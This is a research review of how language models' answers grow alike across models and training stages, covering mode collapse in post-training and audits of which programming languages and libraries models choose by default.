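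Davey and colleagues compared model and human answers to 390 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, with about three human answers per prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in all 13 languages except Basque, where people's answers were more alike.

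The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which can affect a similarity score. The researchers therefore cut every answer to 500 characters and measured how many four-character sequences each pair shared. Two answers from the same model still overlapped about twice as much as two people's answers. The researchers did not repeat this check for answers from different models, so the comparison across models depends on a single embedding model.

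*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises an earlier study for comparing repeated answers from one model with answers from different people, since one person asked twice might also repeat themselves. But people are not perfectly consistent, and the paper cites an experiment in which participants selected different sentences from a text when they repeated the task later.

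Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same model. The comparison is therefore a reasonable way to estimate what readers will encounter. It does not show that a model produces fewer distinct ideas than a single person, which would require asking the same people repeatedly.

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) examined writing mathematics problems and giving feedback on essays, two tasks that teachers already give to chatbots. The baselines were 1,477 problems from a published school curriculum and 3,021 essay comments by 61 experienced teachers. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received the same unit descriptions or essays. The researchers removed unusable output, such as problems without a solution, and compared sets of equal size.

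Self-BLEU was 73 to 136% higher for the models' mathematics problems than for the human ones, and 45 to 98% higher for their feedback. The researchers then replaced names and numbers in the problems, and quotations and suggested wording in the feedback, with placeholders. This reduced the gap in mathematics to 25 to 56%, partly because the human score rose to 0.60 and no score can exceed 1. In feedback, it widened the gap to 66 to 105%.

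The next table shows the three studies' results, with Wenger and Kenett's distances converted into similarities so that higher numbers mean more similar answers. The studies used different embedding models and prompts, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Study and task | Measure | Same model | Different models | Human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and Kenett, unusual uses | Embedding similarity | – | 0.54 | 0.26 |
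| Wenger and Kenett, chains of words | Embedding similarity | – | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Wenger and Kenett, unrelated words | Embedding similarity | – | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Davey and colleagues, open-ended prompts | Embedding similarity | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Tan and colleagues, mathematics problems | Self-BLEU | 0.68–0.93 | – | 0.39 |
| Tan and colleagues, mathematics problems | Embedding similarity | 0.49–0.74 | – | 0.35 |
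| Tan and colleagues, essay feedback | Self-BLEU | 0.39–0.54 | – | 0.27 |
| Tan and colleagues, essay feedback | Embedding similarity | 0.31–0.37 | – | 0.25 |

The mathematics comparison probably overstates the difference. Curriculum writers can look back at the problems they have already written and avoid repeating them, while a model in this experiment had no access to its earlier answers. The researchers also removed duplicates from the human set.

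Tan and colleagues also sorted the problems and feedback by what students had to do. About 49% of the human mathematics problems required a calculation, compared with 81% of the models'. Problems that required students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations each made up less than 1% of the models' output. In feedback, 48% of the teachers' comments called for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, compared with 73% of the models'. The models produced even more of what was already most common in the human material. These counts are better evidence than Self-BLEU that the models' range of ideas is narrower, because they measure the task and not its wording.

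### Similar ideas in different words

Qiu and colleagues measured how much variety a user gains by switching models. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random pairs of answers, which usually respond to different prompts. They combined the three as

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{different}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}}$$

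$N$ is 1 when answers from different models are as close as repeated answers from one model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 for different models and 0.101 for the same model, so $N$ is 0.719 / 0.794, or 0.91. A high $N$ means only that another model adds little variety beyond what resampling one model gives. The answers could still vary widely, because the same-model distance could itself be large.

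For the 18 models in this comparison, $N$ was much lower for wording, at 0.34 for BLEU and about 0.1 for the standard phrases that open and close answers. Users who compare two chatbots may therefore notice the different wording more than the similar content.

Whether models are growing more alike also depends on the measure. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the test of unusual uses, the average embedding distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They took one answer per model for each prompt. Because they treated each list of uses as a single text, changes in list length could have affected the larger decline.

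Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026 and also found that embeddings of different models' answers moved 10% closer together. But by their sentence-level measure, which agreed better with people's judgments, the models moved 9.6% further apart. The distance between models rose on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed significantly, while the distance between answers from the same model fell on 17 of 22. In these families at least, repetition within a model has increased more clearly than likeness between models.

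### Why different models give similar answers

Researchers usually suggest three causes of similarity between models: overlapping training data, training on text that other models generated, and similar post-training. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgments, also mentions the network design and next-token objective that most models share. These causes are all plausible, but few experiments separate their effects.

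Correlated forecasting errors can also be weaker evidence of likeness than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests shared data, feedback training and architecture as explanations. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because every forecaster faces the same outcomes, even unrelated forecasts produce correlated errors. If half of the events happen and two forecasters each pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would have a correlation of 0.8.

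The best evidence for shared data comes from base models, which have not had post-training. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the text "Sure! Happy to help. Here is a metaphor about", followed by a topic, and sampled 100 completions. The table shows each model's most common metaphor and how often it appeared.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
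| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

The models come from three different developers, but they agree on two topics and nearly agree on a third, since light, candles and lighthouses are related images. They had these preferences before any post-training. Their answers varied more without the assistant-style opening, so the preferences are clearest when the text looks like a chatbot's reply.

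In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a metaphor occurred in the training data did not by itself predict which one a model would favour, so this result does not show that the models simply copied the most common metaphors. Some of the shared preferences may come from model-generated text, since base models now learn from a good deal of it. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting to converge because it had seen more assistant-style text.

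The evidence that training on generated text makes different models' answers alike is mostly circumstantial. Jiang and colleagues suggest it as one explanation for the phrases that unrelated models share. For example, when asked to describe a range of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". But people also use stock phrases in advertisements, so both models could have learned this one from the web. Patel and colleagues say their analysis cannot rule out a hidden link between the companies' models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A proper test would be to train two models on the same data, but with generated text included for only one of them.

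The evidence that post-training makes models' answers more alike is more direct. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and so had different pre-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252. Preference tuning reduced it by about a third, to 0.172, and reinforcement learning reduced it slightly further, to 0.164. The wording also became more alike. The Allen Institute for AI developed both post-training pipelines, so the result shows what similar post-training can do, but rival companies' methods may have less in common.

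If the causes of this similarity were specific to each company, a company's models should resemble one another more than they resemble competitors' models. Wenger and Kenett found almost no such difference. The average distance was 0.441 among five Llama models and 0.445 among models from different developers. This is consistent with causes shared across the industry, though five models are too few to rule out a modest difference.

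Greater ability may also make a model's answers more alike. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translated into a language, the more the similarity of its repeated answers exceeded that of people's answers. They interpret this as a trade-off between performance and diversity. But weaker models also make more errors, which make answers differ without adding ideas.

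## Finding the training stage at which answers narrow

Base models have favourite answers, such as comparing time to a river, but their answers vary far more than those of the assistants built from them. To find the stage that narrows the answers, researchers study open model families such as OLMo and Tülu, because the Allen Institute for AI releases a copy of their weights, called a checkpoint, after each stage of post-training. Most companies do not publish these intermediate checkpoints.

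### Sampling after every stage

The researchers give every checkpoint the same prompts, draw the same number of answers with the same sampling settings, and score each set of answers for variety. The variety lost at a training stage is the score of the checkpoint before it minus the score of the checkpoint after it.

Some conditions are hard to keep identical across checkpoints. Assistants are normally prompted with a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which words come from the user, while base models normally continue plain text. If only the later checkpoints get the template, the first measured drop in variety includes any effect of the template. Temperature is also hard to match fairly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled every checkpoint at 0.6, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0. A low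 temperature usually reduces variety more in a model that has more of it, so this choice probably makes the loss from training look smaller.

Wrong answers also raise the diversity score, but nobody wants the errors back. For tasks with checkable answers, researchers therefore score each checkpoint twice, once on all its answers ($D_a$) and once on the correct ones only ($D_c$). The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

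$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

Suppose training lowers the average distance between answers from 0.40 to 0.20, and the average distance between correct answers from 0.30 to 0.18. The drop among correct answers is 0.12, which is 60% of the overall drop of 0.20. The other 40% comes from getting rid of mistakes.

### The 2022 observation and its correction

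Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's answers to one or a few likely ones, and is named after the mode, the most likely value in a distribution. An influential early description, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was much more confident and much less varied than its base model, davinci. The post's original title attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older kind of preference tuning, which uses a reward model.

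Conjecture then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and changed the title. OpenAI later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on examples people had written and on model answers that human raters had given top marks. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in this fine-tuned model than in RLHF models, and reported that RLHF models were sometimes more varied than base models.

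The correction weakened the argument that reinforcement learning had narrowed the model's answers, but not the argument that human preferences had. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI's method used the same human feedback data as RLHF. Raters chose which of the model's answers it would learn to imitate, so their preferences could have narrowed its answers without reinforcement learning.

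Karouzos and colleagues report that *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts. Answers to different prompts can become more alike if a model writes in one style whatever the question. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) point out in *I've Seen How This Goes* that other researchers could not rescore the answers because Kirk and colleagues did not release them.

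### Annotators who prefer familiar text

One explanation blames the people who judge the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators like text that is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have found for people in general. They call this typicality bias. To model it, they write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = Q(x,y) + \epsilon(x) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

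Here $Q$ is the answer's real quality and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model, such as the base model, gives that answer. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much annotators favour likely text, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Preference tuning usually looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. It maximises

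$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. This problem has a known solution, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting the biased reward turns the $\alpha$ term into an extra power of the reference probability. The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels:

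$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{Q(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the factor containing $Q$ is also the same for all of them. Their probabilities are then proportional to the reference probabilities raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes shares of 50, 30 and 20%. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, the exponent is 6, and the shares become about 95, 4 and 0.4%. A small $\beta$ magnifies even a slight preference among annotators for the familiar joke.

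To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers had the same rating for correctness. The answer that a base model found more likely tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An increase of one standard deviation in likelihood raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42 to 47%. In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more likely one in about 52 to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

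These checks are evidence of a mild bias, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be easier for a model to predict. Most of the four additional datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and in one of them GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people.

The narrowing that a bias of this size would cause is harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the matching value of $\alpha$ for a 100-token answer is about 0.006. The effect of the same bias then depends on $\beta$, which is a training setting. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent would be only 1.06, and the three jokes would keep shares of 51, 30 and 19%. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the exponent would be 6.7, and the collapse would be nearly complete.

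Zhang and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints shows that the bias can't be the whole explanation. They had the 70-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 continue poems, and measured variety as one minus the average embedding similarity. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning with DPO. More than two-thirds of the drop in variety came before the model had trained on any preference judgments. The bias toward typical text could still have contributed if it influenced which fine-tuning examples the developers chose, but the experiment did not test that.

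### How the objective can favour one answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same solution but do not need biased annotators. They ask what a perfectly trained model would do, and compare the probabilities it gives to any two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

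Small differences in reward produce very large differences in probability. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another that was equally likely before training ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as probable. Reward models rarely give two answers the same score, so one comes to dominate even when people would see no difference in quality.

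The answer that dominates after training need not be the base model's most common one. If the reward model scores the 30% joke just 0.05 higher than the other two, and $\beta$ is 0.01, that joke's share rises to about 98%. Typicality bias alone would have favoured the 50% joke. Comparing a trained model's most common answer with its base model's could therefore help to separate the two explanations.

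One of Zhang and colleagues' examples hints at how such a test might turn out. When asked to name a US state, a model answered California 95% of the time, although New York occurs more often in RedPajama, a public training corpus. The evidence is weak because the corpus count presumably includes New York City, and how often people mention a state in general text differs from how often they would name it when asked.

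When two answers receive exactly equal rewards, however, the reward term in the formula vanishes and their ratio stays as it was in the base model. This applies to any two correct answers in mathematics, where training typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a base model solves a problem by one method in 50% of attempts, by another in 20%, and gets it wrong in 30%. If training removes all the errors, the methods will have shares of 71% and 29%, which is still five to two. The objective creates no new preference between correct methods, but it doesn't make rare ones more common either, so a method that the base model used once in a thousand correct solutions stays that rare however small $\beta$ is.

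Many researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence instead. The usual "reverse" form penalises a model for producing answers that are unlikely under the reference model, and textbooks describe it as mode-seeking, meaning that it tends to concentrate a model on one peak of the target distribution. Karouzos and colleagues use this idea to explain why DPO narrows answers. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this description holds only for distributions too simple to fit the target. They argue that a language model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks, but the usual rewards and settings define a target with one. In their experiments, raising the rewards of good but unlikely answers made the trained models' answers more varied without making them worse, as one would expect if the target causes the narrowing.

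*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing of answers to maximising expected reward, and treats the KL term as a restraint that developers have to tune carefully. Without that term, a model that always gives the same correct answer receives the same reward as one that uses ten correct answers equally often, so the objective does not favour keeping all ten in use.

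Some trained models favor one answer so strongly that changing the sampling settings cannot restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts that called for an even choice among several options. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the gap between the leading option and its rival exceeded 14 units on the natural-log scale, or odds of over a million to one. Even at temperature 2, the odds would be about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the problem to post-training for instruction following.

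### One base model, three training routes

These arguments about rewards say nothing about supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies examples. Karouzos and colleagues compared the stages using 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from the same base model. They followed three routes:

- **Think** starts with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
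- **Instruct** continues from the fine-tuned Think model with about 2.2 million further examples. These leave out the reasoning and come from more sources, including three versions of GPT. DPO and reinforcement learning follow here too.
- **RL-Zero** applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, with rewards for different skills.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics problems, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning from the Think models' output and scored only the final answers. The table shows changes in embedding diversity as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

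| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The fine-tuning figure for Instruct compares the model with the base model, not with the Think checkpoint from which its training began. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of fine-tuning raised this to 62%. Training on a wider range of examples can therefore restore some variety, but DPO and reinforcement learning then removed more than the model had regained.

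The loss of diversity varied widely between tasks. The Think route lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, which covers contested values, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's diversity by only 5% on average, but by 37% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, 16 answers from a finished model had a Vendi score of about 1.3, meaning they were about as diverse as 1.3 completely different answers.

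Answers became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. On story prompts, the Think model's distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 by the end of training, while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Repetition within a single text also lowers the n-gram score, and base models sometimes repeat themselves, so part of the rise may come from less repetition within each text.

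A third measure used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers implied or contradicted each other. On PRISM, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, even though their embeddings were close together. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or being inconsistent. In the Instruct model's answers, contradictions no longer outnumbered agreements.

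The narrowing came with better writing, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. It rated the finished Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models' stories kept nearly all the base model's variety but beat the base model's stories only about half the time. None of the RL-Zero rewards was for creative writing, so training put little pressure on these models' stories to improve or narrow.

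### Turning the reasoning off

A Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning might itself lead every attempt to the same conclusion. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. They conclude that diversity did not recover on any task and that training had built the narrowing into the weights.

Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, the finished Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on one set of news articles and from 0.092 to 0.167 on another. On the other 12 tasks, it changed by less than 0.06.

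Some of the extra variety in summaries may come from bad ones. With reasoning off, the model's win rate against reference summaries fell by 48% on the first set of news articles. Measuring variety among only the good summaries would help test this explanation, but a summary has no single correct answer to check it against. Accuracy also fell on tasks that have a correct answer, by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but the final answers on those tasks stayed as uniform as before.

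### Losing mistakes or losing alternatives

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues worked out how much of the lost diversity remained when they counted only correct answers.

| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
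| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Training mostly removed mistakes in the programming tasks, which supports the view that the loss of diversity is quality control. When the model had to follow instructions, training mostly removed valid alternatives, which supports critics who call the loss harmful.

The split also depends on how the researchers measure difference. When they compared the structure of correct programs instead of the embeddings, the Think model's HumanEval solutions had an average distance of 0.53. The base model's correct MBPP solutions reached 0.89, but the gap may partly reflect the different problems. The score for correct answers can also cover different problems for weak and strong models, because a weak model produces two or more correct answers mainly on easy problems.

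Losing alternative answers matters for majority voting, in which a program samples several answers and keeps the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4, but the Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

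On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception itself.

### Why studies blame different stages

Earlier studies disagreed about where the steepest drop in variety occurs. Karouzos and colleagues cite studies that found it at DPO for stories and at supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. Khoriaty and colleagues followed OLMo 2, also with 7 billion parameters, through all its training stages. They drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, cut them to equal length, and used a separate base model to measure how improbable each answer was given the other nine. They then lowered the score for incoherent text, so that random words would not count as variety.

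The next table shows the results as a share of each base model's score. The measures differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Model and task | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tülu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% | – |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B, general requests | 68% | 59% | 58% |
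| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B, NoveltyBench prompts | 77% | 65% | 63% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |

In every row, fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss of variety relative to the base model. Later stages can remove only the variety that remains. DPO removed about half of that remainder in Tülu 3, more than a third in Instruct and about a tenth in Think. Researchers who started with the fine-tuned model would find a large effect of DPO in some families, but they would miss the earlier loss in every family.

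Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared models trained on human or AI preferences with versions that had only instruction fine-tuning. They had the models simulate groups of people and compared the variation within each simulated person with the variation across the group, because a group whose members all answer at random around the same average can look varied without any real differences of opinion. The preference-trained models were generally less diverse, and none of the models was as diverse as people. The result shows that preference training reduced diversity, but not whether instruction fine-tuning had already reduced it more.

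The drop at fine-tuning is also less certain than it looks in the table. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the OLMo 2 base model plain text and every later checkpoint its chat template, so the largest drop they measured coincides with a change of format. Fortier and colleagues found that base models' answers already vary less after an assistant-style opening. Giving the base model such an opening would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

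Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to the fine-tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match its examples, so examples from two teachers that give similar answers should produce a narrow model. On this account, DPO had little effect on the Think model because its answers were already so alike, while the Instruct model, trained on a wider range of examples, had more variety to lose. The explanation fits how fine-tuning works, but the Instruct model also had an extra round of training and learned from answers without reasoning, either of which could have contributed.

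Reinforcement learning had only a mild effect on the RL-Zero models, even though they trained without a KL term to limit the change. This is consistent with the argument that maximising reward causes collapse, because that argument describes a model that has finished optimising, and these models were far from finished. They solved 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. Most of the 15 tasks also fell outside what any one model was rewarded for. The versions rewarded for passing code tests kept less diversity on average than those rewarded for following instructions, so the kind of reward also matters.

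No published comparison here changes only the fine-tuning data. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts and the same number of examples, using answers from two teachers for one copy and from many teachers for the other, and then apply identical DPO and reinforcement learning to both. Karouzos and colleagues expect that using more teachers would slow the loss of diversity without changing its final level, because their Think and Instruct models finished at almost the same level.

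## Auditing which languages, libraries and services models choose

In code, a model's repeated answer may be a programming language, a library or a cloud service. A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs can use, and a cloud service runs on another company's computers and does a job such as storing files or recognising speech. When neither the prompt nor existing code determines which to use, the model makes a default choice. Default choices are easier to count than metaphors, because code has to include the names of the tools it uses. They also have longer-lasting effects, since switching to another database or cloud provider can mean rewriting much of a program.

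### How an audit works

To audit a model's choices, researchers start with tasks that describe what a program should do, and discard any that name a tool, such as a language or library. They open a new session for each request so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and collect several programs per task. A script then finds the tools in each program. For Python libraries, it can look for import statements, which show that a program loads a library but not that it needs it. For cloud services, it can look for a provider's package names and web addresses.

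The researchers should also list the suitable tools for each task before they see any answers. Some choices are clearly wrong, such as writing a browser extension in Python, because web browsers run JavaScript but not Python. Other choices require judgement, especially when the user may only want a quick prototype. In a separate session, the researchers ask the model which tool it would recommend for the same task, and compare this advice with the code.

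The next table uses invented numbers for one model that wrote 20 programs for each of four tasks.

| Task | Suitable languages | Languages in the 20 programs | Language the model recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | JavaScript, TypeScript | JavaScript 20 | JavaScript |
| Sales report from a spreadsheet | Python, R | Python 20 | Python |
| iPhone app | Swift, Objective-C, Dart | Swift 16, Python 4 | Swift |
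| Trading system with very fast responses | C++, Rust, Java | Python 14, C++ 6 | C++ |

The top-choice share is the share of programs in the most common language for the task. For the four tasks it is 100, 100, 80 and 70%, or 87.5% on average. Eighteen of the 80 programs (22.5%) are in an unsuitable language. The other 62 (77.5%) use the recommended language. If we compare only the most common language for each task with the recommended one, they match in three of the four tasks.

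A high top-choice share need not be a problem. The browser extension has the highest possible share and no unsuitable programs, while the trading system has the lowest share and 14 of the 18 unsuitable programs. The overall percentage of unsuitable programs depends heavily on which tasks are included. Without the trading system, it would be only 7%. Writing more programs for each task would not remove this dependence.

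### Popular libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. In the library test, each model wrote three programs for each of 525 Python tasks from a public benchmark. All eight models favoured the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts.

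In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, the benchmark's reference solution did not use it. Of the 305 tasks with no NumPy in the reference solution, the models used it in 192 (63%). NumPy was not necessarily a bad choice in these tasks, since a task can have several good solutions. The main prompt also included an instruction to use an external library, but the models showed similar preferences under looser versions of the prompt.

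Each model that Twist and colleagues tested used 32 to 39 different libraries, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions to the same tasks. They point out that more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in a single month, but by the baseline of the reference solutions, the models used so few because of the tasks.

The researchers then asked each model 100 times for "the initial code" of five larger projects. All eight models used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of their database projects. To see whether the models overlooked newer tools, the researchers compared common choices with alternatives that were gaining stars faster on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like.

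| Purpose | Common choice (first year on GitHub) | Use | Faster-growing alternative (first year on GitHub) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | pandas (2010) | 58% of tasks | Polars (2020) | none |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% of tasks | Plotly (2013) | one task |
| Web server | Flask (2010) | 88% of programs | FastAPI (2018) | 9% of programs |
| Computing on many machines | Dask (2015) | 52% of programs | Ray (2016) | 16% of programs |

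GitHub stars measure interest in a library and are weak evidence of whether it suits a task. Some models were also trained too early to learn much about the newest tools. For example, GPT-3.5's training data end in September 2021, when Polars was about a year old.

The models differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask (48% to 39%). Qwen 2.5 Coder accounted for most of the use of Ray, choosing it in all 100 of its programs, while Llama and Mistral chose Dask in all of theirs.

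### Python as the default language

Twist and colleagues tested which programming languages models choose by giving them six sets of short tasks that did not specify a language. Each model chose Python for 90 to 97% of the tasks. The exception was a set whose published solutions are in Java, where both Claude models used Java for more than half of the tasks, so the wording of a task can apparently influence the choice of language without naming one.

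The researchers also devised five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a web server that handles many requests at once and a low-latency trading platform. Languages like C++ and Rust usually run faster than Python and give programmers more control over memory. Across eight models and five projects, Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations (58%) and JavaScript in eight. None of the 4,000 responses used Rust.

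The 58% is a share of combinations, not programs, and it depends on the researchers' view that Python suits none of the five projects. That view is easiest to defend for the trading platform, where seven of eight models mostly chose Python. It is harder to defend for a program with a graphical interface, which may not need much speed. The researchers also asked only for initial code, and some users would be happy with a Python prototype at that stage.

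### Advice and code

When Twist and colleagues asked the models to list the best languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the model's most-used language in only seven of the 40 combinations. The models rarely ranked Python highly for these projects, and some lists left it out.

The researchers also compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They found no statistically significant correlation for languages. This adds little to the count of seven in 40, because the test often could not have given a significant result. If a model writes all 100 programs in one language, every other language ties for last place, and the correlation is not significant even with a list that has that language at the top. For libraries, nine of 40 correlations were significant, five of them for the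 web scraper, a program that collects data from websites.

The models' answers may conflict because the two requests resemble different kinds of training text. Articles that compare languages for fast trading systems probably recommend C++, while short example programs that follow a plain description are often in Python. A model that matches both kinds of text well could therefore recommend C++ for such a system and then write it in Python.

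### How well models write each language

Choosing Python makes sense if the model writes it better than other languages. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested how well five models write in nine languages by giving them the same 3,011 LeetCode programming puzzles in each. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and language, and LeetCode's system judged the programs. The table shows the share it accepted for three of the models.

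| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 42.0% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.7% | 45.5% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% | 39.2% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% | 2.0% |

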